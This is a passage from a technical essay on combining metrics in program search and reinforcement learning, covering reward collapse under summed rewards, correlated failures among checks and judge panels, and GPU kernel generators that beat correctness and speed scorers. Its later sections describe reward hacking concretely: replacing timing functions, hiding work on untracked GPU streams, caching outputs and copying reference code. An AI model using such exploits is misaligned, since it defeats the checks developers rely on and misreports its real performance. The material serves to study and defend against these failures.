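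The loss of accuracy was clearest on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 29.8% before training to 23.1% with GRPO, but only to 29.4% with GDPO. The other two models also lost accuracy on AIME with both methods, though less with GDPO. In return, all three models became far more concise. The share of the smallest model's answers that exceeded the length limit fell from 91.5% to 10.8% with GRPO and 6.5% with GDPO.

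An obvious response is to reduce the weight on length. Liu and colleagues tried this on a 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. They also tried a conditioned length reward, which an answer earns only if it is both short enough and correct. Each cell below gives accuracy on AIME, then the share of answers over the length limit. Before training, accuracy was 55.4%, and 85.6% of answers were over the limit.

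| Weight on length | GRPO, plain | GDPO, plain | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.50 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

With the plain reward, halving the weight on length hardly changed how often answers ran over the limit. Even at a quarter of the original weight, the model kept more than 95% of its answers within the limit. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model often maximises a much easier reward regardless of the weights. That is slightly too strong, because accuracy under GRPO rose from 50.2% to 53.3% as the weight on length fell, though no weight they tried restored it to its level before training.

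With the conditioned reward, a short wrong answer no longer earned anything. Accuracy exceeded the starting level in seven of the eight settings, but more answers ran over the length limit. AIME is a small test, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the same pattern appears in the average over five mathematics benchmarks. At full weight, GDPO with the conditioned reward averaged 70.4% accuracy, with 4.9% of answers over the limit, while GRPO with the plain reward averaged 68.3% accuracy, with 0.9% over the limit.

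A coding experiment tested the effect of adding a third reward. The first two rewarded the share of tests passed and short programs that passed them all. The third rewarded code that ran without errors, even if its output was wrong. With GDPO, adding the third reward reduced the share of faulty programs on all four benchmarks, in one case from 13.2% to 2.5%. The pass rate also fell on all four, by between 0.2 and 3.3 points. But with GRPO, the pass rate rose on three of the four, so the experiment doesn't show that an extra reward always lowers performance on the main one.

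### Why the easier reward wins

A simple model by Li and colleagues shows how the sum of two rewards can be higher for the wrong behaviour even when both rewards are accurate. Suppose one strategy always gives short answers, which are right 10% of the time. The other works the problem out, giving answers that are right 91% of the time and short 10% of the time. With both rewards weighted at 1, the first strategy earns an average of 1.10 and the second earns 1.01. The first scores higher, despite usually being wrong, because it always earns the full reward for brevity. Li and colleagues prove that, if each update follows its average value, GRPO ends up with the first strategy whichever one the model is more likely to use at the start.

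Giving correctness more weight than brevity helps only on problems that the model solves often enough. If the weights are 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, and no answer can earn both rewards, trying to be correct has an expected reward of 0.9 times the chance of success, while a short answer is certain to earn 0.1. Brevity therefore has the higher expected reward on any problem that the model solves less than once in nine attempts. GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of answers. If every answer in a group is wrong, only the brevity reward varies, so the division cancels its weight, and a short wrong answer is reinforced as strongly at a weight of 0.01 as at a weight of 1.

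The problem is milder in program search than in language model training. When no candidate program passes any tests, the ranking depends entirely on the other metrics, however small their weights. But as soon as one passes, it gets full credit and can move to the top. A language model in training may almost stop producing attempts that could pass before one does.

Li and colleagues tested the prediction on mathematics problems, adding a reward for answers under 200 tokens. The table shows the share of problems each model solved at least once in four attempts and the average answer length in tokens.

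| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.140 (479) | 0.076 (497) |
| Correctness only | 0.481 (328) | 0.634 (310) |
| Equal sum | 0.138 (9) | 0.220 (9) |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 brevity | 0.202 (40) | 0.213 (9) |
| Separate advantages, then added | 0.151 (9) | 0.217 (9) |
| Lower of the two rewards | 0.142 (9) | 0.219 (9) |

An answer of nine tokens is a bare guess in the required format. Ichihara and colleagues developed the table's separate-advantage method, a forerunner of GDPO. It prevented the collapse in their translation task but made almost no difference here. The damage is also much greater than in the NVIDIA experiments, probably because 200 tokens is a far tighter limit than 4,000. When good answers can satisfy both rewards less often, adding the rewards together gives the model more incentive to give one up.

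Combining speed and correctness, two standard metrics in program search, produced similar results. Li and colleagues trained the same models to write programs, with one reward for passing every test and another for running in under 60 milliseconds. Adding the two rewards together cut the smaller model's success rate from 0.325 to 0.096 and the average running time from 359 to 12 milliseconds. When they tightened the limit to 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could meet, the smaller model solved nothing, and 98% of its programs exited almost at once, resembling candidate C.

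Another of their tests is relevant to Google's advice to calibrate weights in trial runs. The second reward was deliberately faulty and gave credit for any negative answer, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. Weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for the faulty reward did little harm to the larger model, which solved 61.6% of the problems, compared with 63.4% with the correctness reward alone. With the same weights, the smaller model solved only 4.0%. Trying five weights from 0.1 to 0.5 for the faulty reward on the smaller model only changed how long the collapse took.

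### Whether addition is to blame

Defenders of multiple metrics can accept all of this and reply that the problem is adding the metrics together, not having several. The sorting example supports this. If the scorer uses each candidate's lowest metric as its score, A gets 0.60, C gets 0.20 and B gets 0.10, and there are no weights to tune. An extra metric can then never raise a cheating candidate's score, because the lowest of five numbers can't be higher than the lowest of four. It can still lower the score of an honest candidate that happens to do badly on it.

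Lin, Nian and Fang (2026), in *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs*, used a rule close to this in a program search. Their candidates were programs that rank search results with the help of a language model. The score combined a quality term a, the improvement in ranking over the starting program, with an efficiency term b, the share of tokens saved:

score = 1 + min(a, b) + 0.05 × (a + b).

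Improving the weaker term raises the score 21 times as much as improving the stronger one by the same amount, so a large saving in tokens can't easily make up for bad rankings. The search found programs that used an average of 12,676 tokens per query, compared with 71,800 when the score counted only quality. Ranking quality was 0.305 instead of 0.346, but well above the starting program's 0.257. Lin and colleagues didn't run the same search with a plain sum, so the result shows that the rule can work but not whether it works better than a sum.

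The captioning work offers some further support. An earlier model, trained mainly to write captions that help answer questions, gained 12.6 points on a test of usefulness but lost 16.6 points in a contest judged on overall preference, and its captions were three times as long. Ye and colleagues trained the same base model with three rewards and separate advantages, and it improved on both tests and on a third for correctness and completeness. They also changed how the reward handled length, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the separate advantages.

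But Li and colleagues' results limit the reply, because using the lower of two rewards failed almost as badly as adding them. An answer earned that reward only if it was both right and short, so a careful solution that ran to 300 tokens got no more credit than a wrong one. The smaller model raised its share of right and short answers from 0.6% before training to 12.5%, but it did so by guessing. A gated reward worked. It gave nothing for a wrong answer, half the full reward for a correct but long one, and all of it for a correct and short one. The smaller model then solved 45.3% of the problems, with answers a third shorter than when only correctness was rewarded.

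## Whether different checks fail independently

If every check passes a flawed candidate, no rule for combining their results can reject it. Three independent checks that each pass 5% of flawed candidates would together pass only one in 8,000. But three checks with the same individual rates can together pass far more if some flaws are harder to spot than others.

Suppose that 10% of flawed candidates are subtle and have a 50% chance of passing any check, while the other 90% never pass one. Each check still passes 0.10 × 0.50 = 5% of flawed candidates, so a designer who tests the checks one at a time sees nothing wrong. Together, three checks pass

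0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.0125,

or 1.25%, a hundred times the independent figure.

In this example, a subtle candidate's chance of passing the second check is the same whether or not it passes the first. But a flawed candidate that passes the first check must be subtle, so its chance of passing the second is 50% instead of 5%.

A blind spot that all the checks share is worse. Suppose 2.4% of flawed candidates pass every check, and each of the rest has a 2.6% chance of passing any given check. Each check's false-pass rate is again 5%. The table gives the share of flawed candidates that pass all the checks in each case.

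| Number of checks | Independent checks | Subtle flaws | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.25% | 2.4% |
| 10 | almost zero | 0.01% | 2.4% |

When flaws are subtle, each new check halves the number of false passes, and it takes ten checks to do as well as three independent ones. If the checks share a blind spot, adding more after the second prevents almost no further false passes.

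### Separately written programs

Engineers met the same problem in N-version programming, where several teams each write a program from the same specification and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and says its cost mostly limited it to safety-critical systems. People have begun experimenting with it again because language models now write programs cheaply.

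Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out why such programs fail together. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on input x. If two teams work separately, the chance that both of their programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average and Var is the variance, a measure of how much the difficulty differs between inputs. The first term is the independent figure. The variance can't be negative, so the independent figure is too optimistic unless every input is equally difficult.

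For a scorer, the checks take the place of the programs, and the flawed candidates take the place of the inputs. θ is the chance that a check wrongly passes a particular candidate. In the example with subtle flaws, θ has an average of 0.05 and a variance of 0.0225, so two checks together pass 0.0025 + 0.0225 = 2.5% of flawed candidates, mostly because of the variance. Making every check stricter reduces the average but doesn't make the checks independent.

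Eckhardt and Lee had no data on θ, the proportion of programs that fail on a given input, so they calculated results for distributions they thought plausible. In one of them, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the rest causes at most 10% of programs to fail. The average program fails twice in 10,000 runs. A majority vote of five programs reduces failures about a hundredfold, and it takes 17 programs to get the failure rate below one in a billion. If the programs failed independently, five would reduce failures more than 100,000-fold, which would be enough to get below that rate.

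They also found that adding programs can make a majority vote less reliable if more than half of all programs fail on some inputs. A scorer that requires a candidate to pass every check avoids this problem, because adding a check can never increase the number of flawed candidates that pass.

The best-known test of independence, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), came a year later. Working separately, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system that examined radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, which differed between programs so that testing wouldn't filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million random cases and compared its results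 with those of a 28th program that had already survived several million tests.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Programs written at different universities also failed together. One from Virginia and one from California did so 325 times, when about two would be expected if their failures were independent.

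About half of the 45 faults affected more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the two possible arrangements. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification for either mistake.

One of their possible explanations is that compilers and tests catch the unusual faults first, leaving the common ones. The same could easily happen in program search. Each round removes the flaws that the checks find easily, so a growing share of the surviving flaws are ones that all the checks tend to miss.

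The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson didn't conclude that N-version programming fails to improve reliability. Some supporters of the method still attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. A later review, *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), finds clear evidence that separately written programs bring some gain in reliability, but agrees with Knight and Leveson that the programs can't be assumed to fail independently. It adds that the actual dependence is hard to assess.

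### Deliberately different checks

Eckhardt and Lee's result applies when every team draws on the same pool of methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989) considered teams that have to use different methods and may therefore find different inputs difficult. If θA and θB are the difficulties for methods A and B, then

P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to do badly on the same inputs and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. When it is negative, the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

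Two checks can fail on different candidates, which is the idea behind the counter-metric argument. Suppose that a tenth of flawed candidates fool a code reviewer half the time but never pass the held-out tests, that another tenth pass the held-out tests half the time but never fool the reviewer, and that the rest always fail both checks. Each check then has a false-pass rate of 5%, but no flawed candidate passes both.

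In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (2000), Littlewood, Popov and colleagues applied both models to the search for faults in a single program. They proved that repeating one method, such as random testing, never does better than independent checks would, because a fault that survives the first round is probably one that the method is bad at detecting. Two different methods do better than independent checks exactly when their covariance is negative. They thought this unlikely for separately written programs but more plausible for different ways of finding faults, since testing and reading code can target different kinds of mistake.

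A scorer with several required checks is also an easier case than a majority vote, because it rejects a candidate if any one check detects the flaw. For some systems that need only one working version, Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to divide different methods among the versions. They found no simple equivalent for two-out-of-three votes.

But the covariance depends on the flaws as well as on the checks. Two checks may complement each other on the mistakes programmers usually make, yet both miss a kind of flaw that only a search would find. A designer who measures the covariance on ordinary bugs could therefore underestimate it for the candidates the search later produces.

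### Panels of language model judges

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether language models from different companies give independent opinions when used as judges. The study used nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and 1,000 questions from each of four tasks. For three of the tasks, 100 people had answered each question, and the majority answer counted as correct. In two of these (MNLI and SNLI), the judges had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the third (AlphaNLI), they chose the more plausible of two explanations. In the fourth task, RewardBench, they chose the better of two responses.

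Kohli measured independence with a formula from survey statistics. If k judges' errors have the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

For n independent judges, it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

On MNLI the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The table compares the accuracy of the panel's majority vote with that of its best single member and the accuracy that Kohli's simulation of independent judges predicted.

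| Task | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The simulation gave each judge its real error rates and allowed for some questions being harder than others. Shared difficulty, as Kohli measured it, explained only 7% of the 22-point gap on MNLI, or 13.5% with a finer measure of difficulty.

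Unanimous verdicts matter most for a scorer that requires every judge to approve. On MNLI, the nine judges all agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Some MNLI questions are ambiguous, so a "wrong" answer may be defensible. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 independent votes.

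Choosing judges from different developers helped little. Pairs from the same developer had only slightly more correlated errors than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different developers. Keeping only the best judge from each developer left seven judges, equivalent to 1.93 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

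Kohli then tried to recover the lost accuracy by weighting the votes. One method estimated each judge's error rates without access to the correct answers. Another used the correct answers to give more weight to accurate judges. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges on any task. A third method, which gave less weight to judges whose errors were correlated, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority vote on AlphaNLI.

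On 51 of the 1,000 MNLI questions, all nine judges were wrong, so no weighted vote could choose the right answer. On the other questions that the panel got wrong, at least one judge was right, but it wasn't consistently the same one. Fixed weights can favour a judge that is usually right, but they don't change when a minority is right about a particular question.

Other studies also find shared errors. Kohli cites *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025), which compared more than 350 models. It found that, on some benchmarks, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

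*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang et al., 2026) compared 18 models from six families and found that they failed together more often than question difficulty could explain. Judges whose errors resembled those of the model they were judging also tended to approve too many of its wrong answers. This is especially concerning in program search, where the model that reviews a candidate may be closely related to the one that wrote it.

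Kuai and colleagues had more success with weighting. They gave less influence to judges that shared errors with the other judges or with the model under review, and accuracy was 3.5 percentage points higher than with a majority vote. Kohli's methods didn't account for errors shared with the model under review. But the result is compatible with Kohli's main finding, since weighting can reduce the influence of redundant judges without correcting a mistake that all the judges make.

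The effective number of votes also does not fully show how safe a scorer is. The examples of subtle flaws and a shared blind spot have the same correlation between checks, about 0.47, so under the formula three checks are equivalent to 1.54 independent ones in both. But the share of flawed candidates that pass all three checks is twice as high in the blind-spot example, and adding more checks barely reduces that share.

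### Ensembles under optimisation

Kohli's judges rated a fixed set of questions, but a search adapts to its judges, which can make their shared errors matter much more. The earliest detailed evidence concerns reward models, which developers train on pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. A language model trained to score well on a single reward model eventually learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates. Two 2023 studies tested whether an ensemble of reward models would prevent this and reached different conclusions.

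*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used five reward models that differed only in the random seed for the final stage of training. A much larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment. It supplied the preferences the five models learned from, and its scores counted as the true quality of an answer. In some experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the preferences to imitate human disagreement.

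"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" compared three ways of combining scores from several reward models: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. When the researchers picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, using the lowest score or the penalized average practically eliminated overoptimization, in which scores keep rising while the answers get worse. The plain average did so only when the researchers had not added errors to the preference data. In reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the penalized average also needed a small penalty for moving too far from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced the quality of the answers.

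Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They trained 25 reward models for each task and model size by combining five seeds for pretraining, the first stage of training on general text, with five seeds for fine-tuning. Ensembles did better when their members had different pretraining seeds than when they differed only in fine-tuning. In one summarisation test, another model rated the summaries chosen by the first kind of ensemble above ordinary ones 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the second kind and 85.3% for a single reward model.

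But every ensemble shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers that were lists rose to about 50%, although only 8% of the answers people preferred were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, and they became short and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. The members of each ensemble rewarded the same habits, so combining their scores didn't discourage those habits.

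Much of the disagreement comes from what each study treated as the truth. Coste and colleagues trained their reward models to imitate the gold model and judged the results with it. Many of the remaining errors came from noise and limited data, which can affect each reward model differently. A trick that also fooled the gold model would have counted as a real improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences, in which features such as length can correlate with quality without causing it. All the reward models can learn the same misleading association from such data, and the researchers looked for its effects in the answers themselves. They also trained each language model roughly to convergence, and argue that some models in the earlier study might have exploited their reward models further with longer training.

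Both studies found that ensembles usually did better than a single reward model, so the evidence favours using them. As Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model against one reward model, other reward models increasingly disagreed with that reward model's rankings, which suggests that the language model was learning its peculiarities. An ensemble removes much of the benefit of exploiting one member, but a search can still exploit the errors that the members share.

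In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to solve primary-school mathematics problems without using the correct answers as a reward. Instead, an evaluator model read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward increased with the probability it gave to "Yes". When the model evaluated its own work, accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost matching a version trained with the correct answers.

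When the researchers continued training for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty claims that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or repeated the final answer over and over. The evaluator tended to reward such confident statements.

Rentschler and Roberts then used four evaluators, adding models from three other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed in the same way. The model had found phrasings that most of the evaluators accepted.

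The experiment combined the evaluators by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities. With this method, one very low probability reduces the reward more than it would if the probabilities themselves were averaged, but less than if the lowest score were used. Using the lowest score had worked better for Coste and colleagues, but it wasn't tested here. One of the four evaluators was also the model being trained. The result therefore doesn't rule out every ensemble of four, but it shows that using models from several developers can fail to prevent a collapse.

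Putting the true answer in the evaluator's prompt for a small share of the problems worked much better. Accuracy stayed stable through the extended training when 10% of the prompts included the answer, and declined slightly but didn't collapse when only 1% did.

Showing the evaluator the true answer on 1% of problems is enough, even though empty phrases still earn a high reward on the other 99%. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's idea of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also help. If empty phrases raise the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99, the reward rises by only 0.095. If an evaluator that can see the true answer cuts the probability from 0.90 to 0.0001, the reward falls by 9.1, which is 96 times as much. A check on 1% of problems can then nearly cancel the gain from the other 99%. The experiment doesn't test this explanation,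 and a scorer that merely withheld credit on 1% of problems might not have the same effect.

### Where a check gets its evidence

These results suggest that where a check gets its evidence matters more than how many checks there are. The four evaluators all relied on their own ability to assess the same solution, written by the model they were judging, so a persuasive solution could influence all of them. The model could not change the true answer, which came from outside the solution.

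*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) provides a more direct comparison because it kept the judges the same and changed only the evidence. Three small language models had to accept or reject short factual claims, some of which the researchers had made false by changing a number or a name. The researchers first measured how often all three judges accepted a false claim that a stronger model could recognise as false. Without reference material, this happened for 15.9% of the claims with changed numbers and 3.1% of those with changed names. These rates were 3 and 18 times higher than if the judges had made mistakes independently. When the judges could read a trusted passage on the subject, it never happened.

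The changed claims were easy to check against the passages, since each differed from its passage in one detail. A test with scientific claims was harder, because the judges had to compare them with published abstracts not written for the test. Giving the three judges the abstracts reduced the number of false claims they all accepted from 10 out of 190 to zero. Without the abstracts, a panel of larger models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, still unanimously accepted 21 of the 190 false claims.

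Outside evidence also made the judges less likely to reject good work. Without references, a majority of the small judges accepted only 58% of the true claims in the test with changed numbers, but with trusted references a majority accepted all of them. Stricter voting can't achieve this, because it rejects more good work along with the bad.

But a new source has its own weaknesses. Zhou and Lin also tried claims that contradicted themselves. The panel accepted about 1% of these without references and 14% with references. The references helped the judges find errors of fact, but not errors in a claim's own logic. Poor references also led the judges to reject more true claims. When the judges rechecked every scientific claim they had accepted against passages from a simple search tool, the share of false claims accepted fell from 21% to about 2%, but the share of true claims accepted also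 fell, from 60% to about 30%.

The third view also has a nearly trivial interpretation. A check that uses the correct answer to a mathematics problem should be hard to fool, because that answer is almost the quality the designers want. Many program searches have no answer key, because their aim is to discover something new. The view is more useful as advice to rely on evidence that a candidate can't influence, such as the scorer's own copy of the memory limit that one of the Berkeley programs deleted.

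This advice can be hard to follow because metrics with different names may depend on the same evidence. Correctness, speed and memory use, for example, may all be measured in one run of the candidate in one harness. Conversely, two correctness checks may have different sources if one runs the program and the other is a mathematical proof. The number of checks still matters once their sources differ, because one source can reveal flaws that another misses.

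### Measuring dependence in a scorer

For a particular scorer, the question of independence is open to measurement. Zhou and Lin use a ratio that works for any set of checks:

lift = share of flawed candidates that pass every check ÷ product of the separate false-pass rates.

Independent checks would have a lift of 1. A higher lift means the checks share errors, and a lower one means each tends to catch what the others miss. The example with subtle flaws has a lift of 100. The designer also needs the joint false-pass rate, because lift can be high even when the risk is small. In Zhou and Lin's experiment, changed names had the higher lift, but the judges unanimously accepted changed numbers five times as often.

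Very low joint failure rates are difficult to verify. To be 95% confident that three checks together pass fewer than one flawed candidate in 8,000, a designer would have to test about 24,000 flawed candidates without all three checks passing any of them. Butler and Finelli go further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently at the failure rates required of software on which lives depend.

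A designer who only wants to know whether a third check is worth having can run a much smaller test, which measures how many flawed candidates that passed the first two checks also pass the third. About 5% will pass if the checks are independent, compared with 50% with subtle flaws and 97% with the shared blind spot. A few dozen candidates are enough to tell 5% from 50%.

The candidates should come from the later rounds of a real search, since planted bugs may not resemble the flaws that selection favours. Someone also has to identify the flawed ones by a method the scorer doesn't use, such as expert review or a much larger set of tests. Otherwise, flawed candidates that pass every check will count as sound, and the measurement will miss the cases it is meant to find.

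A good result can also stop holding when the type of error changes. In one of Zhou and Lin's tests, the panel accepted about 1% of self-contradictory claims but 43% of claims containing changed numbers. A search can cause a similar change by moving on to a new kind of exploit, so the designer would have to repeat the measurement as the search continues.

Testing the third view requires comparing two searches that use different versions of a scorer. One version would have an extra check that uses the same evidence as the existing checks, and the other would have an extra check that uses a new source of evidence. Both added checks would have the same false-pass rate on ordinary flawed candidates. The searches would run for the same number of rounds, and reviewers who didn't know which scorer had selected each program would count the exploits among the winning programs.

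## How GPU kernel generators beat correctness and speed checks together

A GPU kernel is a function that a graphics chip runs on many threads at once, usually to do arithmetic on large arrays. Kernels largely determine how fast an AI model trains and responds, and writing good ones takes rare expertise, so researchers have tried using language models to write them. In the usual task, the model gets a slow but reliable program, often written with the PyTorch library, and has to write a kernel that produces the same output in less time.

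Single exploits have often beaten both the correctness and speed checks in GPU kernel scorers. The scorer runs the reference program and the new kernel on random inputs, compares their outputs and times the new kernel. The two checks look like a good pair because they measure different things, and the obvious way to cheat on speed is to skip some of the work, which should make the output wrong. Scorers also usually require a kernel to pass the correctness check before its speed counts, so speed can't compensate for a wrong answer.

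An early case was the AI CUDA Engineer, which the Japanese company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. It used evolutionary search with language models to write kernels for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, and Sakana claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch. Outside analysts couldn't confirm the speedups. Sakana then stated that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The newsletter Import AI (2025) credits the discovery to a Twitter user who had examined some of the kernels. This one flaw was enough to defeat both metrics, because a kernel whose output isn't checked can run fast by leaving out work.

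### Rejected kernels in SOL-ExecBench

The most detailed count of such exploits comes from NVIDIA. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, took 235 kernel problems from 124 AI models and scored each kernel against a physical limit. If Tₖ is the kernel's run time, T_b the run time of an already optimised baseline, and T_SOL the shortest time the hardware could take ("SOL" stands for "speed of light"), the score is

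S = 1 / (1 + (Tₖ − T_SOL) / (T_b − T_SOL)).

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the physical limit scores 1. With a limit of 50 microseconds and a baseline of 100, a kernel that takes 75 microseconds scores 0.67. As in most kernel scorers, a kernel must pass the correctness check for its speed to count.

To produce strong baselines, Lin and colleagues had AI agents optimise every problem over several rounds. After the first round, the agents had access to the valid kernels from the previous one. Runtime checks and a language model that read the code rejected 589 submissions as exploits. This was 14.5% of the total, which implies about 4,060 submissions. The table sorts the exploits by how the correctness and speed checks failed. The last count is the remainder, assuming each submission is counted once.

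| How correctness and speed failed together | Exploit | Submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Slack in the error tolerance bought speed | Lowered precision | 259 |
| The candidate could alter the process that measured it | Altered timing functions | 134 |
| The two checks measured different work | Work hidden from the timer | 100 |
| The two checks measured different work | Reused cached outputs | 67 |
| The two checks measured different work | Other ways to hide or skip timed work | 29 |

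The agents lowered precision by doing the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers where the problem called for 32-bit ones, then converting the result back. This is faster, and the rounding errors can be small enough to pass the correctness check. The check has to allow some error because two correct kernels that add the same numbers in a different order get slightly different sums. But errors within the tolerance don't lower the score, so agents can gain speed by giving up as much accuracy as the check allows.

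Lin and colleagues responded by tightening the tolerances. They still allow lower precision inside a kernel if the input and output types match and the result is accurate enough, so this group of exploits is the closest to ordinary engineering. Excluding this group leaves 330 rejected submissions, or about 8% of the total.

Some candidates cheated more plainly by replacing the function that reports elapsed time with one that reported a shorter time. They could do this because Python lets a running program replace functions in its own process. The kernel could still compute the right answer and so pass the correctness check. NVIDIA fixed this by verifying, before and after each run, that the critical timing functions were still the originals. Sakana's exploit interfered with the correctness check instead.

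The remaining 196 submissions didn't need to alter anything. A GPU can work through several queues of operations, called streams, and the timer covered only the main one. A kernel that put its work on another stream appeared to finish almost at once, and its correct output was ready by the time the scorer checked it. Other kernels computed the answer during the correctness check, stored it, and returned the stored copy in the timed runs. In one case, the agent recorded a sequence of GPU operations for replay. The recording step produced the right output, but the timed replays did no work.

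In these cases, each check measured accurately. The designers wanted the same work to be both correct and fast, but the scorer established only that the output was correct when checked and that something had finished quickly.

The total of 589 covers only the exploits the defences recognised. Lin and colleagues don't report how many of these submissions would have passed the correctness and speed checks alone. They also found that new exploits still appear occasionally, so a person reviews every kernel proposed as a baseline.

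### Repairs to the harness

Other projects had the same gap between the timer and the correctness check. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write faster kernels for the 250 tasks in KernelBench, a widely used benchmark. In their first version, 82 of the 250 kernels (32.8%) ran work on extra streams that the timer did not track, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold. The final system has an average speedup of 3.12-fold and a median of 1.42-fold.

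More correctness tests wouldn't have exposed the hidden streams. Li and colleagues compare outputs on 1,000 random inputs, where earlier work used five, but a kernel that does its work on a stream the timer doesn't wait for can still return the right output on all of them. They found that instructions in the prompt weren't enough to prevent this, and the fix was to make the timer wait for every stream to finish. Users also discovered kernels that returned a placeholder and did the computation only when the correctness check read it. The harness now checks that the output is an ordinary array, already in memory, before it stops the clock.

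Both repairs made the existing speed metric cover the work that the correctness check was assessing, without adding a new metric. But Li and colleagues did add one new check. When the reward jumps sharply, a language model inspects the code, using the three most similar known exploits as examples. They also capped unusually large rewards, which limits the reward from any exploit, even an undetected one. They don't report an exploit rate after these changes, so it isn't clear how much each one helped.

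### Checks that the kernel does the work

Another group of exploits gets past both checks even when both measurements are accurate. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, gave each correct kernel a score of

S = 0.3 + (baseline time / kernel time)

and each incorrect one zero. A small language model learned to copy the PyTorch reference program into its answer. The copy is correct and as fast as the baseline, so it scores about 1.3, while an honest kernel that runs at half the baseline's speed scores 0.8. Neither metric establishes that the model has written a kernel. Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger model, which still left the hardest operations to PyTorch, so they gave zero to any answer that used PyTorch's own operators. This rule is a new check, based on the source code.

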